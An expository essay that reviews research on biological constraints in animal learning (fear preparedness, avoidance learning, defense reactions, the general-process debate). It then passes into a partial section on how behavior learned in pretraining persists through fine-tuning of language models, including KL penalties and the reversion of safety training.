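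They do, however, provide good evidence that rhesus monkeys learn some fears more easily than others. The evidence for faster learning in people is much weaker. In Stussi's analysis, the early advantage of threatening over neutral pictures was statistically significant, but a second test, which weighed the evidence for and against a difference, was inconclusive. The model showed no difference in how quickly people learned from the shocks themselves.

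The third claim is about both attention and fear. The search tasks support an advantage in attention, but the evidence for greater initial fear is less consistent. Before conditioning, Öhman's group sometimes found larger skin responses to threatening pictures, while Stussi found no difference between the three kinds of picture. The laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys readily reached over toy snakes before they saw the films. Other primates may differ, since Öhman and Mineka cite evidence that squirrel monkeys need less learning to fear snakes than rhesus monkeys do.

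## Why some escape responses are hard to teach

Some ways of escaping danger are much easier to teach an animal than others. If a tone warns a rat of a shock and a doorway leads to a safe compartment, the rat learns within a few trials to run through when it hears the tone. If the rat has to press a lever to prevent the same shock, it may still be failing after hundreds of trials. Rats readily press levers for food, so the movement is not too hard for them. According to the textbook *Ecological learning theory*, psychologists attributed the difficulty to biological constraints on learning.

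### Fear and relief

A rat avoids a shock by acting in time to prevent it, and escapes a shock by ending it after it has begun. Escape is easy to explain, because the end of pain can reinforce whatever the rat has just done. But when a rat avoids a shock, nothing happens. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) says that behaviorists were unwilling to explain an action by a shock that never came.

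The psychologist O. H. Mowrer offered a solution in 1947, known as two-factor theory. First, the animal learns by Pavlovian conditioning to fear the warning signal. When it then does something that ends the signal or gets away from it, its fear drops, and this relief reinforces the response as food would. In Mowrer's view, the animal is escaping from the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

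The theory does not predict that pressing a lever should be harder to learn than going through a doorway. In both tasks the tone frightens the rat, the correct response ends the tone, and the rat feels relief. A rat that seldom touches the lever has fewer chances to learn, but that is also true when the rat is working for food.

Persistent avoidance was another problem for two-factor theory. Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier when a buzzer warned of shock, then turned off the shock for good. Repeatedly sounding the buzzer without shock normally extinguishes fear, but the dogs kept jumping long afterward. Seligman and Johnston later proposed that an animal learns to expect a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, so a dog that always jumps never discovers that staying has become safe. Their theory explains the dogs' persistence, but it treats all avoidance responses alike,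 so it doesn't explain why lever pressing is hard to teach either.

### Taking the task apart

In the usual avoidance experiment, the same response prevents the shock if the rat is early, ends it if the rat is late, and turns off the warning signal. Robert Bolles, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues separated these effects to find out which mattered.

Bolles, Grossen and Hargrave gave rats 60 trials in a running wheel or 30 in a one-way box, where a rat always runs from the same dangerous side to the same safe side. When rats were too late to avoid the shock, some groups could end it by responding, while others got a shock of fixed length. Being able to end the shock made no difference to learning in either apparatus. But Bolles, Stokes and Younger had found in 1966 that it mattered in a shuttle box, where the rat has to run back and forth between two compartments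 that are dangerous in turn.

*Species-specific defense reactions in escape-from-fear situations* (Crawford, Masterson and Wilson, 1977) reports that turning off the warning signal also mattered much more in the shuttle box than in the wheel. In 1969 Bolles and Grossen found that its importance varied from one response to another. Even where it helped, rats learned just as well when the experimenters instead presented a different stimulus after each correct response. Relief from the signal was therefore not essential, and the rats may have needed only some sign that they were safe.

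Bolles and Grossen also found that rats in a running wheel could learn to avoid shock by rearing up on their hind legs, but much more slowly than by running. Running in a wheel doesn't take a rat anywhere, so the runners weren't helped by reaching a safer place. Shettleworth's hamsters showed that rearing is not always hard to reinforce.

### Flee, freeze or fight

In 1970 Bolles proposed that danger narrows a frightened animal's behavior to a few species-specific defense reactions, which are unlearned responses such as freezing, fleeing or fighting. He argued that an animal can learn an avoidance response quickly only if the response is one of these reactions. Bolles reasoned that a wild animal cannot rely on trial and error to learn defense, because its first mistake may kill it.

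In this theory, training mainly eliminates the reactions that fail. Suppose a rat can avoid a shock by running, but freezes when the tone sounds. The shock punishes freezing, so the rat runs on a later trial, gets no shock, and runs on the trials that follow. A rat that must press a lever also freezes and gets shocked, but then it runs around the box and gets shocked again. It is unlikely to try other responses, such as pressing, until the shocks have suppressed its defense reactions. According to the editorial *Avoidance*, Bolles accepted that animals could learn such arbitrary responses, but expected them to learn slowly.

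Bolles went further and suggested that a defense reaction needs no reinforcement. Once an animal learns that a signal predicts danger, the signal triggers the reaction. Krypotos and colleagues found something similar in people. They showed volunteers one shape that always came before a shock and another that never did, then removed the electrodes and measured how quickly the volunteers made symbolic movements toward or away from the shapes. The volunteers were faster when avoiding the shock shape and approaching the other than when doing the reverse, although avoiding the shock shape had never brought them any benefit.

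One weakness of the theory is that Bolles did not specify how frightened an animal must be before its choices narrow. The theory is also circular, like the weaker versions of preparedness, unless researchers have some way to identify defense reactions besides seeing which responses animals learn quickly.

### Rats that froze at an open door

Rats don't always learn to run away easily, although Bolles's theory predicts that they should. Crawford and colleagues paired a warning signal with shock 35 times, then put each rat in a similar box, opened a door and turned on the signal. The rat could end the signal by crossing a hurdle about 5 centimeters high into a safe compartment. The rats received no more shocks, so the experiment directly tested whether relief from the signal could teach a new response.

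In the first experiment, the rats did not get any faster over 50 trials. The experimenters tried using the same box for both phases, changing the signal, varying the delay between signal and shock, and bringing in an experimenter who didn't know about the earlier failures. Four experiments with 90 rats, and one round of pilot work with another 51, produced no reliable learning. Most of the rats stayed still or crossed erratically. They did no better than control rats, for which the signal had never been a warning because it came after the shock.

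Crawford and colleagues finally got some rats to learn the task well by punishing them for staying still during a single trial at the start. These rats did better than both the unpunished rats and every group in the earlier experiments. The researchers concluded that the signal's main role was to activate an inherited system that controls whether a rat freezes or flees. Other laboratories had widely reported that rats learn this kind of task without such help. But the earlier failures show that a rat can have trouble learning to use one natural defense when another interferes.

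### How near the threat seems

Bolles's theory therefore needed a rule for which defense an animal will use, and Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed one in 1988. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* explains that Ratner had earlier proposed that prey freezes when a predator is far off, flees as it comes closer and fights if caught. Fanselow and Lester replaced physical distance with perceived danger. According to Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum*, an animal's defense depends on how likely it thinks a predator is to eat it. Gazelles, for example, let hyenas come closer than cheetahs before running.

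Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, divides defense into three modes:

- **Pre-encounter:** the animal is somewhere a predator might appear. A rat changes the pattern of its meals so that it gets as much food with less exposure to danger.
- **Post-encounter:** the animal has detected a predator. A rat freezes, which makes it harder to notice.
- **Circa-strike:** the predator is attacking or about to attack. A rat bursts into vigorous movement.

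In a conditioning experiment, the warning signal corresponds to detecting a predator, and the shock corresponds to the attack. This helps explain why rats have trouble learning to press a lever to avoid a shock. During the warning signal, when a press would prevent the shock, the rat stands still. Once the shock starts, the rat begins to move and may hit the lever, but by then a press can only end the shock.

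The theory may also explain why rats are slow to learn to rear. *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats* lists rearing, running and jumping as parts of the reaction to shock. Rearing could therefore be a natural defense but the wrong one for a warning signal.

The rats' behavior at the doorway is harder to explain. If a warning signal makes rats freeze, they should also freeze in the one-way box, yet they soon learn to run there. According to *Safety out of control*, the choice of defense also depends on the surroundings, such as whether the animal can see an escape route. But many of Crawford and colleagues' rats did not move even with an open door in front of them. To predict when a warning will make an animal flee, the theory would have to specify how the animal weighs an exit against the nearness of the threat.

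### Whether freezing depends on its consequences

Fanselow argues that freezing is a Pavlovian response, which an animal makes because it has learned to expect danger, not because freezing has worked before. Shock itself makes a rat jump and cry out. The rat freezes afterward because it has learned to associate the box with shock. A rat shocked as soon as it enters the box has no time to learn about the box and doesn't freeze. Rats also don't freeze if experimenters put them into a chamber at the same moment as a cat. Reinforcement doesn't easily explain why the timing of the shock matters, because freezing would have the same consequences after an immediate shock as after a later one.

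An even stronger test is to punish a defense reaction and see whether it stops. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that received a shock whenever they pulled at a restraint. The shocks made the monkeys pull, and the monkeys apparently could not suppress the pulling enough to receive fewer shocks. Many pigeons on omission schedules had the same difficulty.

However, Crawford and colleagues' rats did improve after the experimenters punished them for staying still, so consequences can make some difference. The punishment may have taught the rats not to stay still, or it may have made the threat seem closer, which should replace freezing with flight according to Fanselow's theory. Giving a control group the same punishment whether or not the rats moved could help distinguish these explanations.

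### Darting mice and a robot predator

Two research groups challenged the rule that warnings produce freezing. One played mice a tone, then white noise, then gave them a shock. The mice came to freeze during the tone but run and jump during the noise. The other group saw some rats dart about during a tone that predicted shock. Both groups concluded that the animals had learned to flee in response to the signal. If so, researchers who measure only freezing could miss other signs of fear.

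*Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* (Trott, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) replicated the mouse result and added control groups that the earlier studies lacked. In one experiment, eight mice received ten pairings of noise and shock, and eight others received ten shocks without noise. When the experimenters later played the noise to both groups, the mice that had never heard it made larger bursts of movement. The mice that had learned that the noise predicted shock froze more.

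Trott and colleagues concluded that learning about the noise mainly produced freezing. The shocks had made the mice afraid of the box, and a sudden new sound then startled them into flight. They proposed that a frightened animal freezes until something changes abruptly, and then bolts. Mice that were already used to the noise before the shocks darted less, as this proposal predicts.

Flight does not require pairing noise with shock, but some of their other results suggest that learning can affect how much flight occurs and when. In a third experiment, mice that heard the noise just before each shock darted more during training than mice that received the noises and shocks separately. At test, they also moved more than the other mice late in the noise, around when a shock would have come. In a fourth experiment, pairing noise with shock increased darting in mice already used to the noise.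 Totty and colleagues also found more flight in rats after paired noises and shocks than after unpaired ones.

A related dispute concerns foraging animals. Kim built a motorized Lego robot that surged at rats as they looked for food, and the rats defended themselves the first time they encountered it. Fanselow argues that evolution could not have prepared rats to recognize this robot, so they must have learned to fear it immediately. That does not quite follow, because rats could have an inborn reaction to anything large that rushes at them.

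Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from some defensive settings, claiming that no fear conditioning occurred because the animals did not freeze. *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats* attributes this inference to how closely freezing is associated with fear conditioning in the laboratory. The inference is weak if the predatory imminence theory is right, because a foraging rat could express fear by fleeing or by changing how it feeds. But researchers who make this argument should specify beforehand what a rat would do if it had learned nothing, because otherwise almost any behavior could count as evidence of fear.

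### How rats learn to press the lever

In 1970 Masterson taught rats to prevent shock by pressing a bar that ended the warning signal and let them run to a safe place. Rats whose presses only ended the signal learned little. This result is a problem for two-factor theory, because relief from the signal was not enough to teach the response well. It is also a problem for Bolles's theory, because the chance to run reinforced bar pressing, which is not a defense reaction.

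Crawford and Masterson (1982), in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning*, reviewed the tests of Bolles's theory and found mixed support for it. Frightened rats were very likely to make the responses Bolles had listed, but they could make others too. Crawford and Masterson also found strong evidence that reinforcement helps establish and maintain at least some avoidance responses.

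Later researchers taught rats to avoid shock by pressing a lever when they had no place to run. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Attenuates the Desire to Actively Avoid*, rats had 15 seconds to press after a white noise began. A press ended the noise and started a 15-second safe period, signaled by a light. Rats that did not press in time received mild, intermittent shocks until they did. They had ten trials a day until they avoided the shocks on more than 80% of trials for two days in a row. Because training lasted as long as each rat needed, the procedure shows that rats can learn lever avoidance, but not that they learn it easily. In *Altered activity of the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala during acquisition*, Jiao, Beck and colleagues (2015) also trained rats to avoid shock with a lever and then studied how the response extinguished.

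Learning to avoid a shock seems to involve learning to stop freezing. *Medial Amygdala Lesions Selectively Block Aversive Pavlovian–Instrumental Transfer in Rats* describes avoidance training as a gradual change in which rats suppress their Pavlovian reactions and begin to perform the trained action. Some rats never make this change. In *Avoidance learning and failure to learn in two strains of rats*, Joffe trained 30 female rats in a shuttle box for 14 days, or 336 to 428 trials. The half that came from a strain bred to be emotionally reactive avoided fewer shocks than the others, and far more of them failed to learn.

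Brain lesions provide more direct evidence that freezing blocks avoidance. According to *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, rats that froze too much and avoided shock poorly could perform the avoidance response after damage to the central amygdala, which is important for freezing. The damage had no effect on rats that already avoided shock well. If it had made every rat better at learning or less sensitive to shock, the good avoiders' performance should probably have changed too, unless they were already near their limit.

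Avoidance also depends on brain regions that are not needed for freezing. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues taught rats to step onto a platform when a tone warned of shock, although this meant leaving a supply of sugar pellets. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* reports that temporarily inactivating either the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, or the ventral striatum, which is involved in motivation, impaired this response. *Active avoidance requires inhibitory signaling in the rodent prelimbic prefrontal cortex* reports that inactivating the prelimbic cortex did not change how much the rats froze. The rats could therefore lose the trained response without freezing more, so avoidance requires more than suppressing freezing.

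A rat can learn to avoid a threat without freezing less. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats learned to step onto a platform within two days of training, and in two of the three experiments they froze more on the second day than on the first. A rat can freeze once it has stepped onto a platform, but it can't press a lever while it is standing still. The difficulty for the trainer therefore depends less on how much the rat freezes than on whether it can freeze and still do the task.

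### Fear and food compared

*Safety out of control* directly compares these failures to conflicts between trained and instinctive behavior involving food. In both, an animal's expectation of something important triggers inherited behavior that displaces the trained response. A frightened rat freezes instead of pressing a lever, much as a hungry pig roots instead of carrying its coin. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour (2009) note that such Pavlovian responses can also be helpful or neutral, depending on the situation. For example, a rat's tendency to flee helps it learn to run through a doorway, and the dancing chicken's scratching did no harm.

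Freezing usually interferes from the beginning, before the rat has learned the avoidance response, and successful training reduces the interference. The pigs' trouble, by contrast, began only after they had mastered the task. Instinctive drift is a shift away from a learned response, so the term does not apply to a rat that never learns to press a lever.

Some avoidance responses are also very persistent once learned, as Solomon's dogs showed. The dogs jumped a barrier, which is a form of flight, so they may have had no stronger natural response to replace it.

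A closer parallel to instinctive drift would be an animal that learns an avoidance response well and then loses it while the shocks continue. Crawford and Masterson cite a 1960 article by Coons, Anderson and Myers titled *Disappearance of avoidance responding during continued training*. Such a decline would count as drift only if a natural defense such as freezing replaced the trained response, since fatigue or weaker fear could also make an animal stop responding.

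## What became of the general laws of learning

By the mid-1970s psychologists had many results that general-process learning theory had not predicted, such as the pigs' rooting and the rats' selective taste aversions. Some psychologists concluded that different kinds of learning follow different laws. Others thought the general laws were sound and only needed adjusting.

### How readers took the 1961 paper

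Marian recalled in her 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing that "the reaction was dramatic." Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists interested in species differences welcomed the paper. She said many of them had disliked modern psychology because it seemed so mechanical. Behavior analysts who took the paper as a rejection of operant conditioning were hostile. She suspected that Keller, who was very outspoken, had said things that some people took the wrong way. She said of Skinner, "we made up with him."

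This is one participant's memory of events 40 years earlier, but the paper's wording makes the hostility easy to understand. The Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They added only near the end that they meant to show weaknesses in the philosophy behind conditioning techniques, not to disparage the techniques themselves.

The Brelands' evidence counted against the three assumptions they had criticized, such as the idea that species differences are insignificant, but it did not show that consequences have no effect on behavior. Instinctive drift presupposes that reinforcement works, since the pigs would not have learned to carry coins without it. The Brelands' company also kept using operant methods after the paper, which is hard to reconcile with the common story that drift refuted behaviorism. The Brelands had trained 38 species by 1961, and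 their company had trained 140 by the end of its 47 years, so most of those species came after the paper.

### From exceptions to a movement

Domjan describes the Brelands' paper as the first major challenge to the general-process approach. Garcia's work on taste aversion followed. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, Garcia antagonized the largely behaviorist establishment by arguing that evolution had shaped the special features of this learning. He had used ordinary laboratory rats, so critics could not attribute his results to an unusual species.

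Even so, Garcia concluded only that two classic principles of conditioning were not necessary for all conditioning. He did not think they were wrong. Other researchers went further, and between 1970 and 1973 three review articles and two edited books turned the separate exceptions into a movement known as "biological constraints on learning". These researchers disagreed about what should replace general laws.

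Seligman wanted researchers to rank associations by preparedness, and he suspected that the laws of learning varied with how prepared an association was. *Biological Boundaries of Learning* (1972), which he edited with Hager, collected examples of misbehavior and other exceptions to the general laws.

Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that evolution had adapted the laws of learning to particular problems, so the laws for feeding need not apply elsewhere. An animal might also have a learning ability that it could use in one area of its life but not in another. For feeding, they proposed that tastes "belong" with illness, meaning that animals readily associate the two, and that animals can learn this association even when the illness comes long after the taste. They still thought a full account of learning should explain what different kinds of learning have in common as well as how they differ.

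Shettleworth (1972) sorted the constraints by which connection was unusually easy or hard to learn:

- Signal and reinforcer: rats easily connect a taste with illness.
- Signal and response: dogs have trouble using the type of signal to decide which way to go.
- Response and reinforcer: hamsters learn to dig for food much more readily than to wash for it, as she reported three years later.

*Constraints on Learning* (1973), edited by Hinde and Stevenson-Hinde, collected work on how learning depends on the species and on what motivates the animal at the time. It also included Mackintosh's chapter on how animals learn to ignore signals that predict no change in reinforcement, a kind of learning that a general-process theorist could have studied in any species.

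These authors agreed that general-process theory was inadequate, but ranking associations, writing separate laws for feeding and sorting constraints into classes are different projects.

### The case for general laws

Logue (1979) gave the main reply in *Taste aversion and the generality of the laws of learning*. She argued that taste aversion follows familiar principles and differs from other conditioning only in its parameters, such as how long a delay the animal can tolerate. Revusky, who also studied taste aversion, compared learning to gravity. A ball falls more slowly on the Moon than on Earth, but the same law of gravity applies in both places.

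Blocking illustrates this argument. An animal learns little about a new signal if it appears together with one that already predicts the outcome well. Both blocking and extinction occur in taste aversion, even though the illness may come hours after the taste.

A standard rule of conditioning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, explains both effects. Each signal has a strength *V*, which here measures the rat's aversion to a taste. After each trial, the *V* of every signal that was present changes by

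η(λ − total *V* of the signals present)

Here λ is 1 if illness follows and 0 if it does not, and η is the learning rate.

Suppose saccharin has a *V* of 0.9 after several pairings with illness, and η is 0.3. The rat then drinks saccharin mixed with vinegar and becomes ill again. Because the saccharin already predicted most of the illness, the vinegar gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03. In a rat with no earlier training, it would gain 0.3. If the first rat instead drinks saccharin alone and stays well, its aversion to saccharin falls from 0.9 to 0.63, then to 0.44 after a second such drink.

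To allow for long delays, a theorist needs to change only η. Suppose η starts at 0.3 and halves with every 2 hours between a taste and illness, but with every 20 seconds between a tone and shock. After a 4-hour delay, η for the taste is still 0.075, which is high enough for a rat to learn in a few trials. After a 4-minute delay, η for the tone is about 0.00007, so the rat learns almost nothing. At the taste's lower rate, the vinegar gains 0.0075 in the trained rat and 0.075 in the untrained one, so the earlier training still reduces learning about vinegar to a tenth, as it did without a delay.

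The rule may also explain why an aversion can last for years. Extinction requires tasting the food without becoming ill, and a person who avoids sauce béarnaise rarely does. Seligman counted the persistence of his own aversion as evidence against ordinary conditioning, but it is weak evidence unless he kept eating the sauce.

Later research helped the defenders of general laws. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, researchers eventually found many of taste aversion's unusual properties in other kinds of Pavlovian conditioning and began to explain them with an expanding set of general principles.

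Researchers had already had a similar argument about imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. Lorenz and Hess claimed that imprinting differed from the kinds of learning that psychologists studied in laboratories. Other researchers replied that the same processes could explain both, as Timberlake (2001) recounts in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*. Experimenters later found blocking in imprinting too.

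### What the parameters leave unexplained

Domjan considers selective associations a harder problem for defenders of the general laws than learning over long delays. He points out that a theorist can treat learning over hours as a single exception, but in Garcia and Koelling's experiment the more effective signal changed with the outcome.

In the original Rescorla–Wagner rule, η is the product of one number for the signal and another for the outcome, so changing the outcome cannot reverse which signal works better, as the earlier example with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 showed. The rule can keep its form and fit the result if each combination of signal and outcome gets its own η. But to predict how fast a rat will learn, a researcher must then either measure every combination or know something about how rats live, which is much what the constraints researchers had been asking for.

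Blocking also doesn't prove that taste aversion and fear use the same mechanism. Most animals would benefit from not wasting effort on a redundant signal, so two separate mechanisms could each have evolved to produce blocking.

Timberlake made a more practical objection to this search for similarities. Free-foraging bees show blocking, as rats do. But they do not show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which animals rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Timberlake argued that when two species share one effect but not another, it is unclear how to interpret the pattern or what experiment to do next.

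### Complaints from inside the movement

Researchers who studied constraints on learning had not produced a successful theory either. In 1980 Seligman called his influential 1970 article "a failure". He had hoped researchers would look for differences in associations across species, niches and stimuli. Instead, they concentrated on similarities, and usually cited his article to pay lip service to evolution.

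Domjan and Galef reached a similar judgment in 1983, although Domjan was known for his research on selective associations. They saw no reason to think that the exceptions to the general laws had anything else in common, since many different mechanisms could produce them. They also complained that researchers often saw a result first and only then labeled it "biological" and suggested an evolutionary purpose for it.

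Samipour (2026), in *A Boojum Worth Taming*, explains the problem with an analogy from a 2022 article by Bowers. Pointing out that a clock is broken does not tell anyone the right time or how the clock works. The analogy is slightly unfair to the best of this research, because Garcia and Koelling did identify which signals went with which outcomes. It fits the Brelands better, since their principle could not predict when a pig would drift.

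Domjan and Galef recommended the comparative method used in biology, in which a researcher chooses species whose ancestry and way of life are known and checks whether differences in learning match differences in way of life. Psychologists had more often given unrelated species the same standard problem and ranked them by how well they did. Researchers can learn little about evolution from such a ranking, because unrelated species differ in too many other ways. Timberlake and Washburne's experiment with ball bearings and seven rodent species is one of the few in psychology to follow Domjan and Galef's advice.

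### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about what they mean for the laws of learning. There are three main possibilities:

- Different laws: animals learn by different rules in different tasks.
- Evolved parameters: the rules are the same, but evolution has changed quantities such as the learning rate.
- Evolved behavior: the rules are the same, but they act on behavior that each species has inherited, which affects what an animal does with what it has learned.

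The best evidence for different laws would be an effect that appears in one kind of learning but not in another, whatever the parameters. The missing extinction effect in bees is a candidate, although the difference is between species rather than tasks. Taste aversion learning over long delays is weaker evidence, because a slowly fading learning rate can explain it and because the ability develops in young rats alongside other forms of working memory.

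Taste aversion shows blocking and extinction, as other forms of conditioning do, which supports the view that evolution adjusts the parameters of general learning laws. Dunlap and Stephens's experiment supports the same view, because their fruit flies evolved to learn better about whichever signal had been reliable. Domjan notes that rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock, though only under conditions very different from those of the selective association experiments. The difference between easy and difficult associations may therefore be one of degree.

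Enquist and colleagues apply the same idea to self-control. Their simulated animal could take a reward worth 1 immediately or wait for one worth 5. It learned to wait after discovering by chance that waiting led to the larger reward. They suggest that cheetahs, which often benefit from waiting after spotting prey, may have evolved a bias toward waiting that helps them discover this. Toads seldom benefit from waiting, so they would not need such a bias. The simulation shows that one learning rule could produce both animals' behavior, but it doesn't show that cheetahs and toads share that rule.

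Misbehavior is the best evidence for evolved behavior. General laws of learning can explain how Boakes and colleagues' rats learned that the balls signaled food. But changing the learning rate would not explain why the rats chewed the balls, or why Shettleworth's hamsters kept interrupting their washing after they seemed to have learned that it earned seeds.

Timberlake thought that laboratory equipment already suited the animals, and he proposed that evolved behavior underlies the standard results too. Willard Small got the idea for the rat maze he introduced in 1900 from passages that rodents had made under the floor of a beach house. Thorndike deliberately gave his cats artificial tasks, such as pulling a ring or turning a latch, but Timberlake had often seen cats hook, pull and turn objects that moved like prey. If he is right, the Brelands ran into trouble because they stopped using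 tasks that suited the animals so well.

The history of the maze supports this idea well, but the comparison with hunting cats is less convincing. Cats do so many things with their paws that an observer could find a natural counterpart for almost any task after the fact. Correct predictions about which new tasks a species will learn quickly would support Timberlake's proposal better.

These possibilities can all be true together. Rats may share a learning rule with many other animals, have an unusually high learning rate for associating tastes with illness, and still chew whatever signals food. The evidence is better for evolved parameters and evolved behavior than for entirely separate laws, partly because a theorist can usually save a general law by adjusting a parameter. This makes the general laws hard to refute, so their survival is only modest evidence that they are true.

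### Where researchers stand now

The main findings of the constraints movement are no longer controversial. Domjan wrote in 2015 that introductory textbooks routinely include selective associations and long-delay learning. The textbook summary from Oxford University Press accepts general learning processes but adds that animals associate some signals more readily with some consequences than with others. *Ecological learning theory* credits the constraints approach with drawing attention to evolution but says it cannot foster an integrated theory.

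Recent work has moved from listing exceptions to asking how learning evolved. In *Perspectives on the Evolution of Learning and Memory Mechanisms*, Krause, Hollis and Papini note that most known animal species can learn and remember, and ask what evolution contributed. Samipour, writing on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, recommends combining the comparative method with Timberlake's behavior systems. The association represents the field that Marian remembered as hostile to the 1961 paper.

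Samipour also describes a different kind of generality, in which actions differ between species and between behavioral systems but their organization may be partly the same. The three stages of a rat's feeding resemble the three modes of its defense against predators, and researchers have found a similar sequence in sexual behavior. Conditioning can change how an animal moves between these stages. Testing how far this pattern extends would require models of the same system in several related species, such as feeding in different rodents, but psychologists have seldom made such comparisons.

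## How pretrained behavior persists in fine-tuned language models

Animal trainers start with behavior that evolution has already shaped. Similarly, developers who fine-tune a language model start with behavior it acquired in pretraining. Some of this pretrained behavior lasts because developers deliberately protect it, and some returns after they have tried to replace it.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

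In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a recipe, a quarrel or a physics lecture in a fitting style, but it does not reliably answer questions as a helpful assistant would.

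Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer the developers want. In reward training, which researchers call reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. As in operant conditioning, the reward depends on what the learner does.

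### A penalty for moving away

Training a language model only to maximize reward can damage it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best policy is then to give the highest-scoring answer every time. In practice, models trained this way wrote less fluent and more repetitive text.

Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the model from before reward training. Training then maximizes

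average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *x*, and π_ref(*x*) is the same probability in the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model now gives. β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference model. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as in the reference model incurs a penalty of β × ln 20, or about 0.3 when β is 0.1.

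The policy that maximizes this total gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

where *r*(*x*) is the answer's reward. The old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

Suppose an unwanted answer is 1,000 times as likely as the wanted one in the reference model, and β is 0.1. If the wanted answer's reward is 0.5 higher, perfect training multiplies its relative odds by e^5, or about 148, so the unwanted answer is still about 7 times as likely. If the reward is 1 higher, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the wanted answer becomes about 22 times as likely as the unwanted one. The table shows how much the outcome depends on β.

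| Extra reward for the wanted answer | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wanted answer 22 times likelier | Unwanted answer 7 times likelier | Unwanted answer 82 times likelier |
| 1 | Wanted answer about 485,000 times likelier | Wanted answer 22 times likelier | Unwanted answer 7 times likelier |

No finite reward removes the unwanted answer entirely. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 and only these two answers available, the model would still give the unwanted one about 4% of the time. Similarly, with pass-or-fail rewards and any β above zero, the best policy never quite equals the original model with its wrong answers filtered out, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

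The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty's reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than the pretrained model. In that case, the penalty also preserves what the model learned from the supervised examples.

### Whether developers still use it

Actual training may not follow the formula exactly. There are too many possible answers to compute the exact divergence, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways of doing this. GRPO, a method DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, includes the penalty, but its usual way of adding the estimate does not optimize the intended total.

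Another variant of the penalty that Shah and colleagues examined has an average effect of zero, so it should keep the model close to its starting point no better than having no penalty. When they used it to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems, training sometimes became unstable. A developer can therefore include the penalty in a program without getting the protection that the formula should provide.

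The penalty is common, but some developers have dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for reward training, leaves it out because a model that learns to reason at length can diverge greatly from the initial model.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reward training may keep a model near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning that performed similarly on a new task. The reward-trained models kept more of their earlier knowledge and abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the new model had diverged from the original, as measured on the new task. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a very close relationship, with an R² of 0.96.

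A simple case shows why the two methods might differ. Suppose a model can earn full reward with either of two styles of answer, one it already uses 30% of the time and another it uses 1% of the time. When the model learns from its own answers, it is rewarded for the familiar style 30 times as often at first, so it will probably settle on that style. When it learns from supervised examples, it learns whichever style their writers used.

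Learning from its own answers also limits what a model can discover. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked problems. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

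Reward training often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k for large *k*, and sometimes lowered pass@k. The paper concluded that all the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the base models. This conclusion may be too strong because, with enough attempts, a base model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning or luck, particularly when the answer is a small number.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the limit is fixed. It agrees that standard training tends to stay within the limit, because a problem with no correct attempts provides no success to reinforce. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets five attempts in training, it has about a 0.05% chance of any success. But the paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can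 take a model beyond what its base version could do. Animal trainers use shaping to get around much the same difficulty.

### The compression argument for reversion

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its main safety training, for instance to specialize it in a subject, and earlier behavior can then return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called this tendency elasticity and tried to explain it by treating a language model as a file compressor.

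A model that predicts text well can compress it well, because likely tokens take fewer bits to encode. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. If a model of limited size compresses several collections of text, it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest collection well.

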